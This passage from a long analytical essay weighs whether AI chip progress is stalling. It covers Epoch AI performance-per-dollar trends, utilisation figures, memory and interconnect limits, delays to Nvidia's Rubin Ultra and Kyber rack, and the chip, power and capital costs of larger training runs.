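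Over a longer period, Del Sozzo and colleagues studied 102 Nvidia data-centre GPUs released from 2007 to 2025. They found that 16-bit speed per dollar of launch price grew 41% a year, before adjusting for inflation. Epoch AI had earlier estimated 30%. Its studies covered about 170 devices, many of them little used in AI, and analysed tensor cores separately from ordinary arithmetic units, while Del Sozzo and colleagues treated them as one series. Their higher figure therefore includes the jump from tensor cores, which Dettmers regards as one-off. Their prices are also uncertain because Nvidia seldom publishes prices for its top products, and they had to leave a third of the GPUs out of the per-dollar analysis.

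They support Dettmers on two points. They consider it implausible that number formats can keep shrinking, and they criticise Nvidia's "Huang's law", a claimed 1,000-fold gain in eight years, for mixing 16-bit speeds with 4-bit ones. They also found that memory capacity per dollar grew only 9% a year and memory bandwidth per dollar 8%, rates at which each takes eight or nine years to double. Dettmers' claim is therefore much less exaggerated for work that depends more on memory than on arithmetic.

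### How far to trust the measure

Epoch AI counts only the price of the accelerator, not that of the server, network, building or electricity. If those other costs stay the same, a customer gets less than 49% more computing per dollar of total spending, though a faster chip can also reduce the servers and floor space needed for a given job.

Google and Amazon design their own accelerators and did not sell them to others in the period covered. Epoch AI values these chips at what the two companies pay their manufacturing partners, while the price of an Nvidia chip includes Nvidia's large profit. This difference explains much of the lead of the TPU v6e and Trainium2 in the table, but it hardly affects the trend. A fit to the Nvidia products that Epoch AI lists separately gives 48% a year, or 36% with the GB300 at its 16-bit rate.

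Peak speed is the weakest part of the measure, because two chips with the same peak can do very different amounts of work. SemiAnalysis's public benchmark, InferenceX, measures how fast accelerators serve models, and its February 2026 edition used close to 1,000 accelerators. According to a summary on the industry forum SemiWiki, Blackwell racks produced 9.7 to 65 times as many tokens per dollar as Hopper, depending on how quickly each user had to receive the answer. Even the low end is about four times the gain in Epoch AI's series.

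That surplus supports both sides. It shows that the newest hardware is far better value for running large models than its peak speed suggests. But the tests compared 4-bit numbers on Blackwell with 8-bit numbers on Hopper, and much of the remaining advantage came from linking 72 accelerators in one rack. Dettmers lists both sources of gain as nearly exhausted. The large rack's advantage also shrank at the fastest response speeds, where the work fits on eight accelerators.

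### Fu's reply

Fu accepts that hardware has limits but denies that AI is near them. Together AI's *Research POV* (2025) gives three reasons. Leading training runs, such as those for DeepSeek-V3 and Meta's Llama 4, often reach only about 20% of their chips' peak speed, and deployed models often run at less than 10%. Developers trained the released models on older hardware, before the newest clusters, with more than 100,000 of the latest GPUs, were fully in use. And current models are already useful for difficult work, such as writing GPU kernels (the small programs that carry out a model's basic operations) under human guidance.

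Fu's utilisation figure of 20% is below the 30–50% that Epoch AI gives for large runs. Part of the difference may come from which peak speed is used as the baseline. DeepSeek trained V3 largely with 8-bit numbers, and a run at 20% of a chip's 8-bit peak is at 40% of its 16-bit peak. DeepSeek also used the H800, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made to comply with US export rules. Model design also affects utilisation. BestHub's *Why DeepSeek‑V4's MFU Drops* attributes a sharp fall to the move to mixture-of-experts models, which make chips spend more time exchanging data. These models need fewer operations per token, and engineers could not recover some of the unused speed without giving up that saving.

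Reports from 2026 confirm that utilisation can be very low. The Information, citing a person who had seen an internal memo, reported that xAI was getting about 11% of the peak performance of its roughly 500,000 Nvidia GPUs. A researcher at a rival called that appallingly low but said that most of xAI's competitors found it hard to get past 40%. According to KOCPC's account of the memo, xAI's president, Michael Nicolls, set a target of 50% within months. The 11% may not be comparable with Fu's figure, because The Information attributes it partly to idle time between experiments, when researchers study results and decide what to try next. Tom's Hardware also blames the mixture of chip generations in xAI's first large cluster, Colossus 1, which made it inefficient for training.

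Raising utilisation from 20% to 40% doubles the useful speed of every chip. If performance per dollar improves by 49% a year, a buyer would wait 1.7 years for new chips to bring the same gain, or about two years at 40%. Training compute grows much faster, so a doubling equals a much shorter period of its growth.

| Change in utilisation | Gain | Equivalent chip progress (49% a year) | Equivalent growth in training compute (4.2-fold a year) |
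|---|---|---|---|
| 20% to 40% | × 2 | 1.7 years | 6 months |
| 11% to 40% | × 3.6 | 3.2 years | 11 months |
| 11% to 50% | × 4.5 | 3.8 years | 13 months |
| 40% to 100% (unattainable) | × 2.5 | 2.3 years | 8 months |

A developer can make each of these gains only once, just as a chip designer can introduce 4-bit arithmetic only once. Companies that already run at 40% utilisation have little left to gain. Fu also counts 4-bit training among the untapped improvements, but 4-bit training raises a chip's peak speed more than its useful speed, so utilisation would fall even as training got faster. Adding the full gain from 4-bit numbers to the full gain from higher utilisation would count some of the improvement twice.

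Fu is right that the chips have unused speed. In deployed models, part of the cause is the problem described in Dettmers' first premise, since the chips sit idle while parameters arrive from memory. Better kernels can shorten the wait, and serving more users at once spreads it over more work, but neither makes the memory faster. How much of the unused speed software can recover depends on the model and the number of users.

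His argument about older hardware is stronger. DeepSeek-V3, which its developers Zhao, Deng and colleagues (2025) list among the notable models of 2024, ran on chips of a 2022 design. According to Epoch AI's sales figures, about 45% of the peak performance sold from the start of 2023 to the end of 2025 was sold in the last six months. Since chips take time to install and models take months to train, almost none of that hardware can have contributed to the models that Dettmers was judging in December 2025. This delay is a reason to expect further progress from chips that companies had already bought, but it isn't evidence about the generation after Blackwell.

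### Where the two agreed

Dettmers and Fu discussed their essays in January 2026 on The MAD Podcast episode *The End of GPU Scaling?*. Both kept their positions on hardware. Dettmers stressed the overhead of moving data, and Fu stressed the hardware's unused speed. They agreed that what matters in practice is how useful AI is and how widely people adopt it.

Both also thought that AI agents had become valuable for skilled work. Fu said that agents could now help with GPU kernels, which he called the "final boss" of programming. He compared directing them to managing interns, who need clear context and well-divided tasks. Dettmers had written nine days earlier that agents should produce more than 90% of code and text. This is consistent with his denial that AGI will arrive, because his definition of AGI requires physical work. The two disagree much less about cognitive work than the titles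 of their essays suggest.

The conversation ended with developments to watch in 2026, including more varied hardware, small specialised models and alternatives to the transformer, the architecture behind most current language models. Including alternatives to the transformer fits poorly with Dettmers' essay, in which he called the transformer close to physically optimal and expected little from other designs.

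### The dated predictions after a year

The shorter version of Dettmers' forecast, one more year of scaling, has failed. The two-year version runs to December 2027 and now looks unlikely as well. SemiAnalysis wrote on 1 November 2026 that the data centres planned for 2027 were largely secure. It considered 2028 less certain, mainly because of a possible long freeze on permits in Texas, a political rather than a physical obstacle. Dylan Patel, the head of SemiAnalysis, expects a physical limit later. According to a summary of Dwarkesh Podcast's *Deep Dive on the 3 Big Bottlenecks to Scaling AI Compute* (2026), he thinks the supply of EUV lithography machines will be the main constraint by 2030 and could cap new AI computing at 200 gigawatts a year. The stock of chips could still grow enormously under that cap, but its growth rate would be limited.

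The mechanism behind his forecast was also absent in 2025, the year he made it. By Epoch AI's figures, buyers that year got 3.1 times as much peak performance as in 2024 for 1.6 times as much money. Better value for money contributed at least as much to that growth as higher spending, even with the GB300 counted at 16-bit precision.

Dettmers suspected from Google's latest Gemini model that AI progress was reaching a plateau, and he wrote that the gains from scaling in 2025 were unimpressive. The systems of 2026 are much more capable, which counts against his view, although their improvement came from better training methods as well as more computing.

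He also warned that AI hardware could turn from an asset into a liability if software improved faster, if open models became cheap to serve, or if users moved to other chips. Users have begun to move to other chips. SemiAnalysis reported in October 2026 that Amazon's Trainium had become good for training as well as running models, and that DeepSeek was supporting Huawei's Ascend chips. But Nvidia's older hardware has kept its value so far. When xAI had more capacity in Colossus 1 than it could use well, its rival Anthropic took all of it, and The Information described developers as desperate for Nvidia's chips.

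It is too early to judge the prediction that rack-level gains will end in 2026 or 2027. The InferenceX results show how large those gains were with Blackwell, but they also suggest why the next gains may be smaller. Once a rack can hold a whole model and serve it efficiently, adding more accelerators to the rack improves performance less.

His boldest claim was that the world had "essentially seen the last generation of significant GPU improvements". Rubin is the first real test of that claim, because Nvidia began producing it after he wrote. Epoch AI's price series stops at the end of 2025, so it cannot yet show whether Rubin provides much more computing per dollar than Blackwell.

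## Memory and the links between chips

A developer who cannot buy faster chips can often buy more old ones instead. This works well for arithmetic but less well for moving data, because a chip has to wait for numbers to arrive from memory before it can multiply them, and chips that share a job have to exchange results. Faster memory and faster links are therefore the hardest parts of a new generation to replace with more old chips.

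### Arithmetic intensity

The arithmetic intensity of a job is the number of operations it performs for each byte it moves to or from memory. A chip has a corresponding ratio, which is its peak speed divided by its memory bandwidth, the number of bytes a second that its memory can deliver. Whichever limit is lower sets the pace:

attainable speed = the smaller of (peak speed) and (arithmetic intensity × memory bandwidth)

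*Data movement limits to frontier model training* (Erdil and Schneider-Joseph, 2024) works this out for the H100. The chip can do about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers, and its memory delivers 3.35 × 10¹² bytes a second, a ratio of about 600 operations per byte. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes 2n³ operations and moves 3n² bytes (two inputs and one output, at one byte per number), which gives an intensity of 2n/3 operations per byte. The matrices therefore need about 900 rows to keep the chip's arithmetic units busy.

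Generating text falls far short of this because a model produces one token at a time, and each token depends on the one before. For each token, a chip serving a single user reads every parameter from memory and uses it for just one multiplication and one addition. At 8 bits per parameter, that is 2 operations per byte, about a three-hundredth of what the H100 could do. Reading a user's prompt and ordinary training are much more efficient, because the model can process many tokens together.

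### One model on one accelerator

A model with 70 billion parameters takes up 70 GB at 8 bits each. It just fits on an H100, for which NVIDIA lists 80 GB of memory. To generate one token for one user, the chip has to read the whole model:

70 GB ÷ 3,350 GB/s = 21 milliseconds, or 48 tokens a second

The arithmetic takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ operations, which the chip could finish in 0.07 milliseconds. Its arithmetic units are idle 99.7% of the time, so doubling their speed would make no noticeable difference.

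The usual remedy is to serve many users at once, so that the chip reads each parameter once for all of them. With about 300 users, the H100's arithmetic would take as long as reading the parameters. But the chip must also store a key-value cache for each user. If the cache takes 160 kilobytes per token, a plausible figure for a model of this size, a conversation of 10,000 tokens needs 1.6 GB. The H100 has 10 GB free, enough for six users.

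Several chips can do better by sharing one copy of the model. The table compares one H100, four H100s that pool their memory, and one Rubin, ignoring any time the chips spend communicating. In each case the memory is full and the chips read all of it for every token.

| | One H100 | Four H100s, pooled | One Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | 80 GB | 320 GB | 288 GB |
| Users at once | 6 | 156 | 136 |
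| Tokens a second for each user | 42 | 42 | 67 |
| Tokens a second per chip | 250 | 1,640 | 9,080 |

One Rubin produces 36 times as many tokens as one H100, though its peak speed on 8-bit numbers is only about 9 times as high. Pooling four H100s recovers a factor of 6.5. The remaining factor of 5.6 is almost exactly the ratio of the two chips' memory bandwidths, and a buyer can make that up with more H100s. So more of the same chips can replace both the capacity and the bandwidth of better memory if the links between them are fast enough.

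The links add a delay that more chips cannot remove. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph put a typical exchange of results among eight GPUs in one server at about 10 microseconds. If the model has 80 layers and needs two exchanges per layer, the exchanges take 1.6 milliseconds per token. Eight H100s can read the model in 2.6 milliseconds, so each token takes 4.2 milliseconds and a single user gets about 240 tokens a second. Eight chips are therefore about five times as fast as one. Even an unlimited number of chips could not exceed 625 tokens a second. Software can partly avoid this limit by guessing several tokens ahead and checking them in one pass, but otherwise only faster links would raise it.

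### What has lagged since the A100

Nvidia has improved some parts of its accelerators much more than others. The table uses dense peak speeds, without the doubling for sparsity. Most of the figures are Nvidia's own, but those for the GB300 come from SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA GB300 NVL72*.

| | A100 (2020) | H100 (2022) | GB200 (2024) | GB300 (2025) | Rubin (2026) | A100 to Rubin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
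| 16-bit speed, trillion FLOP/s | 312 | 989 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 4,000 | × 13 |
| Speed in smallest floating-point format, trillion FLOP/s | 312 (16-bit) | 1,979 (8-bit) | 10,000 (4-bit) | 15,000 (4-bit) | 35,000 (4-bit) | × 112 |
| Memory capacity, GB | 80 | 80 | 186 | 278 | 288 | × 3.6 |
| Memory bandwidth, TB/s | 2.0 | 3.35 | 8 | 8 | 19.2 | × 9.4 |
| Link speed, both directions, TB/s | 0.6 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 3.0 | × 5 |
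| Tokens needed per parameter read | 153 | 295 | 313 | 469 | 456 | × 3 |

Memory capacity has lagged most, followed by the links between chips. Memory bandwidth has grown more than its reputation suggests. The original A100 had 40 GB of memory and 1.56 TB/s of bandwidth, according to an NVIDIA datasheet. Measured from that version, bandwidth has risen 12-fold, almost as much as 16-bit speed.

The 112-fold rise in peak speed exaggerates the imbalance, because smaller formats also shrink the data. The last row of the table accounts for this by showing how many tokens a chip must process for every parameter it reads, in its smallest format, to keep its arithmetic units busy. That number has tripled since the A100, so a chip now needs about three times as many simultaneous users to reach its peak speed. Nearly all the rise came before Rubin, whose bandwidth grew slightly more than its 4-bit speed.

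Designers cannot easily replace external memory with on-chip memory, because on-chip memory cells have stopped shrinking. Nvidia has instead made up for slow growth in each chip's capacity by connecting more chips.

### Scale-up domains

A scale-up domain is a group of accelerators with links fast enough for them to pool their memory and work almost as one chip. In the A100 and H100 generations, a domain was usually a server with eight accelerators and 0.64 TB of memory. The GB200 NVL72 rack has 72 accelerators and 13.4 TB, by NVIDIA's figures. The GB300 version has 20 TB and the Rubin version 20.7 TB. Memory per domain has grown 32-fold since the A100, while memory per chip has grown 3.6-fold.

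Inside a GB200 rack, each chip can send 900 GB a second directly to any other. To reach a chip in another rack, it typically uses a network card that carries 400 gigabits (50 GB) a second, which is 18 times slower.

This difference matters most for mixture-of-experts models. With one user, the chips read only the experts that the current token needs. With hundreds of users, different tokens choose different experts, so the chips read all of them, and each expert serves only a fraction of the users. A model that uses a tenth of its parameters per token needs about ten times as many users as a dense model to keep the arithmetic units equally busy. The domain then has to hold every expert and all those users' caches. SemiAnalysis says the GB200 rack dominates the serving of large mixture-of-experts models because operators can spread the experts over dozens of its chips without using the slower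 network.

A domain's memory therefore limits the size of model that a company can serve cheaply. A model with 2 trillion parameters takes about 1.1 TB in Nvidia's 4-bit format. It does not fit in a server with eight H100s, but it fills only 8% of the memory in a GB200 rack and leaves the rest for caches.

This argument also implies which companies can offer the largest models, and when. Serving all of a company's customers takes about a gigawatt of computing, so the company needs that much capacity in large domains. In late 2025 most of Nvidia's installed chips were still in eight-chip servers, with 0.6 to 1.4 TB per domain for the H100, H200 and B200. Google's TPU v6e offered about 8 TB per domain and Amazon's Trainium2 about 6 TB, so companies that used those chips could serve models with several trillion parameters to everyone. Companies that relied on Nvidia had to keep their main models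 smaller, charge more or ration access until they had enough racks, which would take until mid to late 2026. Google's next TPU, Ironwood, offered about 50 TB in even a small group of 256 chips. On this view, Nvidia's customers would fall behind again, this time in serving models with tens of trillions of parameters, until a larger Nvidia rack was available in bulk in 2028 or 2029.

The delay between a product's launch and its large-scale use is the strongest part of the argument. Nvidia introduced the GB200 rack in 2024, but operators did not have gigawatts of them until 2026. The memory totals are less comparable than they look because the chips are connected differently. A TPU connects directly only to its neighbours, so data for a distant chip has to pass through others, while any two chips in an Nvidia rack are one step apart. The prediction about model sizes is hard to check because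 the companies keep parameter counts secret.

### DeepSeek's 320 GPUs

DeepSeek-V3 is the main counterexample, because DeepSeek served it at low prices from servers joined by an ordinary data-centre network. According to its technical report, the smallest unit that DeepSeek used to generate text with the model had 320 GPUs in 40 servers. If these were H800s, with 80 GB each, the unit had 25.6 TB of memory, more than a Rubin rack, but it was split into 40 separate domains of 0.64 TB. V3's 671 billion parameters would not have fitted in one of those domains even at 8 bits each.

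It could do so because a mixture-of-experts model does not need to send much data between chips. DeepSeek gave each GPU a single expert in each layer, and the GPUs exchanged only the tokens' intermediate results, never the parameters. A rough calculation shows what the slower network cost. Suppose each GPU handles 32 tokens at a time. V3 represents a token by about 7,000 numbers in each layer and sends it to nine experts, using one byte per number on the way out and two on the way back. That comes to about 6 MB per GPU per layer:

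6 MB ÷ 50 GB/s ≈ 0.12 milliseconds per layer, or 7 milliseconds over 58 layers

At 900 GB a second, the same exchange would take 0.4 milliseconds. On the slower network, no user can get much more than 140 tokens a second, however many GPUs DeepSeek adds. That is fast enough for a chatbot but slow for an agent that writes hundreds of thousands of tokens to finish a task.

A model does not have to fit in one domain, so a larger domain mainly increases the speed each user gets. The newest racks should therefore have the greatest advantage where users want quick answers from large models. Nvidia's marketing for Rubin fits this pattern. Nvidia says a token costs a tenth as much to generate on a Rubin rack as on a GB200 rack. None of the rack's specifications improved nearly that much; memory bandwidth rose 2.4-fold and dense 4-bit speed 3.5-fold. But the claim applies to one model, Kimi K2 Thinking,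 at what Nvidia calls highly interactive speeds, where the older rack has to serve few users at a time.

### Generation during training

Memory speed also matters in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The model makes these attempts by generating text, so they have the same low arithmetic intensity as other text generation. No customer is waiting, so a developer can use large batches and accept slow answers, but then fewer rounds of attempts fit into a training run.

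At 50 tokens a second, a 100,000-token attempt takes 33 minutes, so a developer can fit about 3,900 rounds into 90 days. At 250 tokens a second, the developer can fit about 19,400. Extra chips allow more attempts in each round but do not shorten a round. Developers can start new attempts before the previous round has finished, but the model then learns from attempts made by a slightly outdated version of itself. Using fewer, larger rounds probably reduces progress by much less than a factor of five, though the loss depends on the task.

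### How far a training run can spread

In the first stage of training, where the model learns to predict text, the chips process millions of tokens together, so arithmetic intensity is high. It falls as the developer adds chips, because each chip gets a smaller piece of the work. A matrix multiplication has three dimensions, like a block whose volume represents the arithmetic and whose surface represents the data. If the developer halves each dimension to split the block among eight chips, each chip has an eighth of the arithmetic but a quarter of the data, so intensity halves.

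Erdil and Schneider-Joseph used this relationship to estimate how large a training run can become before the chips spend too much time moving data. They modelled a network as a stack of its large matrix multiplications, which make up most of a transformer's arithmetic. Their simulation could divide the work in every way that developers use, giving different chips different parts of the training text, parts of each matrix, layers or experts. For each size of run, it looked for the fastest combination that would finish in three months.

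A token must pass through the model's layers in order, and each parameter update must finish before the next begins. The developer can process more text per update, but beyond a point called the critical batch size, extra text does little to improve the update. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph typically assumed batches of 4 million tokens and 100 blocks of two layers each.

With H100s in eight-chip servers, they found that utilisation begins to fall significantly, to below 80% of what a single GPU can sustain, at about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP for a dense model and 7 × 10²⁸ for a mixture-of-experts model. A dense run of 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP is 1,000 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. At 16-bit precision and 40% utilisation, it would take about 6.4 million H100s three months and cost around $50 billion at the 2024 rental price they quote, $3.50 an hour per GPU.

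Beyond this point, each added chip contributes less. When bandwidth is the bottleneck, utilisation falls roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root or fourth root of the number of chips, so ten times as many chips do only about 4.6 to 5.6 times as much useful work.

The absolute limit comes from delays. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph allow 9 microseconds for each matrix multiplication and the communication that goes with it, based partly on their own measurements of an A100. The limit follows in four steps:

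1. An update needs two multiplications per block on the way forward and two on the way back. With 100 blocks, that takes at least 400 × 9 microseconds = 3.6 milliseconds.
2. Three months therefore have room for about 2.2 billion updates.
3. At 4 million tokens each, the model can learn from 8.8 × 10¹⁵ tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, the best model size for that much text is 4.4 × 10¹⁴ parameters.
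4. Six FLOP per parameter per token gives 6 × 4.4 × 10¹⁴ × 8.8 × 10¹⁵ ≈ 2 × 10³¹ FLOP.

Adding chips cannot raise this limit, because it does not shorten the 3.6 milliseconds. The estimate is rough, since the limit depends on the square of the delay, the batch size, the number of layers and the length of the run. If the developer trains for six months instead of three, the limit quadruples.

Better hardware would raise the point at which utilisation falls:

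| H100 cluster | Dense model, FLOP | Mixture-of-experts model, FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| As sold | 2 × 10²⁸ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| All delays ten times shorter | 1 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁸ |
| Links between all chips as fast as those inside a server | 4 × 10²⁹ | 7 × 10²⁹ |
| Both | 5 × 10³¹ | 1 × 10³² |

Faster links and shorter delays help far more together than either does alone. Erdil and Schneider-Joseph say that expecting both may be unrealistically optimistic, and doubt that delays could fall more than tenfold without a completely different technology.

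A new chip generation does not automatically raise the limit. In the same simulations, the A100 could reach 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP with a dense model, slightly more than the H100, because arithmetic speed per server tripled from the A100 to the H100 while network speed between servers only doubled. Rubin roughly keeps the H100's balance between the two. By Nvidia's figures, its network connection is 4.5 times the speed assumed for the H100 in the simulations, and its 16-bit arithmetic is 4 times as fast. Its 72-chip domain should raise the limit further, since more of the traffic can stay on the fast links.

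Software could matter more than any of this. The largest efficient run grows with the square of batch size divided by depth, so a method that allowed batches ten times as large without adding layers would raise the limit 100-fold. DeepSeek has reported that the best batch size grows much faster with training compute than Erdil and Schneider-Joseph assumed. When they used DeepSeek's rule in their simulation, utilisation fell at 3 × 10³³ FLOP, far beyond any budget. They consider this rather optimistic, partly because many of DeepSeek's models trained on more text than is optimal for their size.

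The study therefore gives only moderate support to the claim that scaling needs new hardware. The largest companies can afford to reach its lower limit, and developers can pass it if they accept lower utilisation. At 4.2-fold growth a year, Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected training runs to approach that limit about three years after their paper, in late 2027. Reaching the upper limit would take about seven years, and developers would probably run out of money first. They estimate that even 10³⁰ FLOP would cost more than a trillion dollars on H100s. The study's results are optimistic because it assumes that chips never fail. It also does not cover reinforcement learning, where separate groups of chips can make attempts independently.

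### Rubin in production

Rubin's main improvement for text generation is its new HBM4 memory. Nvidia lists the Rubin rack as available and says it is "ramping into full production". World Journal's *後黃仁勳時代 Nvidia VR傳延後放量* (November 2026), which relies on unnamed industry sources, says an HBM4 shortage has delayed large-scale shipments from the end of 2026 to the first half of 2027. It adds that GB300 servers still make up most of Nvidia's deliveries. Both accounts can be true, because a factory can run at full production and still ship few racks if memory is scarce.

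In September 2026, Nvidia also cut Rubin's listed memory bandwidth from 22 to 19.2 TB/s and its link speed from 3.6 to 3 TB/s, without an announcement. TechRadar's *Nvidia forced to dial back key bandwidth targets on Vera Rubin hardware* reports larger cuts to the eight-chip version, which has 26% less bandwidth and 2 TB of memory instead of the promised 2.3 TB. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA reduziert Vorgaben für HBM4-Geschwindigkeit und NVLink-Interconnect* reports that the speed of each memory pin fell from 11.7 to 9.6 gigabits a second, and attributes the slower links to trouble keeping the electrical signals clean at the planned frequency.

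These cuts are small beside the improvement over Blackwell, and Nvidia had set itself a difficult target. The industry standard for HBM4 specifies 8 gigabits a second per pin, which gives about 16 TB/s for Rubin's eight memory stacks. Nvidia's first public target, in early 2025, was 13 TB/s, and it raised the figure twice in the following year while AMD was preparing a rival chip. AMD's MI455X now has the better specifications, with 432 GB of memory and 23.3 TB/s, though TechRadar notes that nobody has yet tested either company's figures with benchmarks.

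### Rubin Ultra and the Kyber rack

The larger setback concerns Rubin Ultra, planned for 2027, because each part of the design Nvidia announced is now in doubt. Each accelerator was to have four dies and 1 TB of memory, and a new rack called Kyber would join 144 of them. One Kyber domain would have held about 144 TB, seven times as much as a Rubin rack.

In June 2026 SemiAnalysis reported that Nvidia had cancelled the four-die version. Hardwareluxx's *NVIDIA streicht Rubin Ultra mit vier Compute-Chips* suggests that the very large package may have warped during manufacturing, preventing some dies from making full contact with the connections beneath them. In July SemiAnalysis reported that Kyber had been delayed by more than a year, to 2028, because its central circuit board was too hard to manufacture. The News International's *Nvidia's next-generation AI servers reportedly delayed until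 2028* adds that Nvidia had dropped its fallback, a pair of linked 72-chip racks, after cloud companies objected to the awkward layout. A still larger system, with optical links between eight racks, would probably also be late or scarce. According to *Nvidia's Kyber rack for Rubin Ultra reportedly delayed to 2028* (James, 2026), this leaves Nvidia without a proven way to connect more Rubin Ultra chips than its present rack holds.

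Nvidia disputes the report. A spokesperson told Bloomberg that its "road map is intact", according to Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Climbs Over 1%*. *Rumored Kyber delay seen to have limited impact* (Tu, 2026) treats this as a denial and cites suppliers in Taiwan who expect little effect on Nvidia's chips. But the statement does not include a date for Kyber. A week later, Nvidia's founder, Jensen Huang, promised "giant amounts" of Rubin systems but did not address the delay, as Shilov (2026) observed in *Nvidia's Huang vows to deliver 'giant amounts' of Vera Rubin*. The delay is more likely than not, because SemiAnalysis gave a specific technical cause that Nvidia has not contradicted.

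Memory shortages may further reduce Rubin Ultra's capacity. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia reportedly testing lower memory configs of Rubin Ultra* relays a report that Nvidia has tested versions with 192 and 256 GB, less than the ordinary Rubin has. The three makers of HBM have sold their output through 2027, and the chief executive of one of them, SK Hynix, expects shortages to last until 2030. If Nvidia put 72 chips with 192 GB each into its present rack, the domain would hold 13.8 TB, almost the same as the GB200 rack of 2024. One Nvidia customer said memory per chip was not a top concern, so buyers may accept the lower capacity.

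A 2028 launch would also keep Nvidia's customers at the disadvantage in domain size that the argument about flagship models predicted. If Kyber takes as long as the GB200 rack to reach gigawatt scale, they would not have it in bulk until about 2030. They could still spread a model over several racks, as DeepSeek did over 40 servers, or rent other companies' chips.

### Plans for Feynman

World Journal's sources predict that Feynman, already expected in 2028 with the A16 process and stacked dies, will also use a further generation of memory, HBM5. They estimate that Feynman will use 1,000 watts or more per chip, which is not very informative because the GB300 already uses up to 1,400. World Journal also reports that Huang has resigned from all his posts at Nvidia, and that suppliers wonder whether the specifications and dates will change after his departure.

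HBM5 and closer stacking would address the right bottleneck, but they also make Feynman a risky product. If Kyber also arrives in 2028, Nvidia will be introducing a new rack, manufacturing process, type of memory and way of stacking chips at about the same time. Intel designed tick-tock to avoid combining risks like this.

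## Buying more chips in place of better ones

If Kyber or Feynman arrives late, AI companies can keep buying the accelerators that Nvidia already makes in volume. How far they could get with more chips alone depends mainly on electricity, memory and money.

### The contribution of faster chips

Epoch AI based its breakdown of training compute on 63 models from 2018 onwards, each among the ten largest when it appeared. It fitted an exponential trend to each factor, then calculated each factor's share by dividing the logarithm of its growth rate by the sum of the three logarithms.

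| Factor | Growth per year | 80% interval | Share of growth (rounded) |
|---|---|---|---|
| More chips | × 1.69 | 1.50–1.91 | 41% |
| Longer runs | × 1.53 | 1.37–1.71 | 33% |
| Faster chips | × 1.41 | 1.36–1.48 | 27% |

With fixed hardware, the last row would vanish. Training compute would then have grown about 3-fold a year (4.17 ÷ 1.41) instead of 4.2-fold.

Newer figures on cost and power suggest a similar loss. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that since 2020 the training compute of leading language models has grown 5-fold a year and the cost of training 3.5-fold. If a dollar had always bought the same amount of computing, training compute would have grown only 3.5-fold a year, which is 22% less growth on a logarithmic scale. According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record computing capacity of a single site doubles every seven months and the record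 power capacity every ten. About 30% of the growth in computing capacity therefore comes from getting more computing out of each watt. The three estimates overlap, so they should not be added together.

A hundredfold increase in training compute takes 2.9 years at 5-fold annual growth and 3.7 years at 3.5-fold. Fixed hardware would therefore delay developers by about ten months if their budgets kept growing at the same pace.

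The loss would be larger for running models, where memory and links matter more. Epoch AI's *AI scaling* lists a November 2026 finding that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its peak computing capacity grew 2.6-fold.

### Longer runs

Developers cannot keep extending training runs for much longer. Epoch AI found that the training time of leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and expects it to reach an economic limit of roughly nine months around May 2027. The date is uncertain by more than a year either way.

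The limit exists because a developer who waits can start with better chips and methods. Suppose these improve at a combined continuous rate g, and that a run of length L must end on a fixed date. The effective compute is proportional to

L × e^(−gL)

which is largest when L = 1/g. Epoch AI assumes that hardware improves 1.35-fold a year and algorithms 3-fold, so g = ln 1.35 + ln 3 = 1.40 and the best length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. With fixed hardware, g falls to 1.10 and the best length rises to 10.9 months. A halt in chip progress would therefore make it sensible to train for about a quarter longer, which recovers a little of the loss once.

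### Training runs on Blackwell chips alone

A rough calculation, not a published forecast, shows what larger runs would take if Blackwell remained the best chip available. Suppose a developer uses 100,000 accelerators at 2.5 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s (the 16-bit peak), with 40% utilisation, for 100 days:

100,000 × 2.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 8.64 million seconds ≈ 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP

That is almost twice the largest training run that Epoch AI knew of in mid-2026, about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 4.

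The table uses $80,000 and 2.1 kilowatts per chip, based on two real data centres. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* estimates that SpaceXAI's (formerly xAI's) site of that name in Memphis had cost $35.8 billion by August 2026 and could draw 946 megawatts. Company filings point to about 440,000 Blackwell chips there, which gives $81,000 and 2.15 kilowatts per chip, including servers, networks and buildings. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates* has figures for OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, that imply about $77,000 and 2.0 kilowatts per chip.

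| Training compute, FLOP | Length of run | Chips | Capital cost | Power for computing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 10²⁶ | 100 days | 100,000 | $8 billion | 0.2 GW |
| 10²⁸ | 100 days | 1.16 million | $93 billion | 2.4 GW |
| 10²⁸ | 270 days | 430,000 | $34 billion | 0.9 GW |
| 10²⁹ | 100 days | 11.6 million | $930 billion | 24 GW |
| 10²⁹ | 270 days | 4.3 million | $340 billion | 9 GW |

A training run of 10²⁸ FLOP, 500 times Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, is already possible. According to Epoch AI, Colossus 2 had reached the peak speed of 1.475 million H100s and 1,246 megawatts of power by late November 2026. That equals about 580,000 Blackwell chips, which could finish the run in 200 days. SpaceXAI would have to reserve the whole site for the run, but it now shares the site with Anthropic and the coding company Cursor.

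A run of 10²⁹ FLOP, even spread over nine months, would need more than half of the combined 15.7 gigawatts at the 99 large sites that Epoch AI tracks. Training mostly in four bits could cut the requirement by a factor of about 2.8, to 1.5 million chips and 3.2 gigawatts, with a small loss in quality. The run would also exceed the size at which Erdil and Schneider-Joseph expected clusters of eight-chip servers to lose efficiency.

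The capital cost overstates the cost of one run, because the owner keeps the chips. If the chips last five years, a 100-day run uses up 5.5% of their life, so a run of 10²⁸ FLOP on a $93 billion cluster consumes about $5 billion of hardware. Someone must still raise the full $93 billion to build the cluster.

### Asterisk's argument from memory

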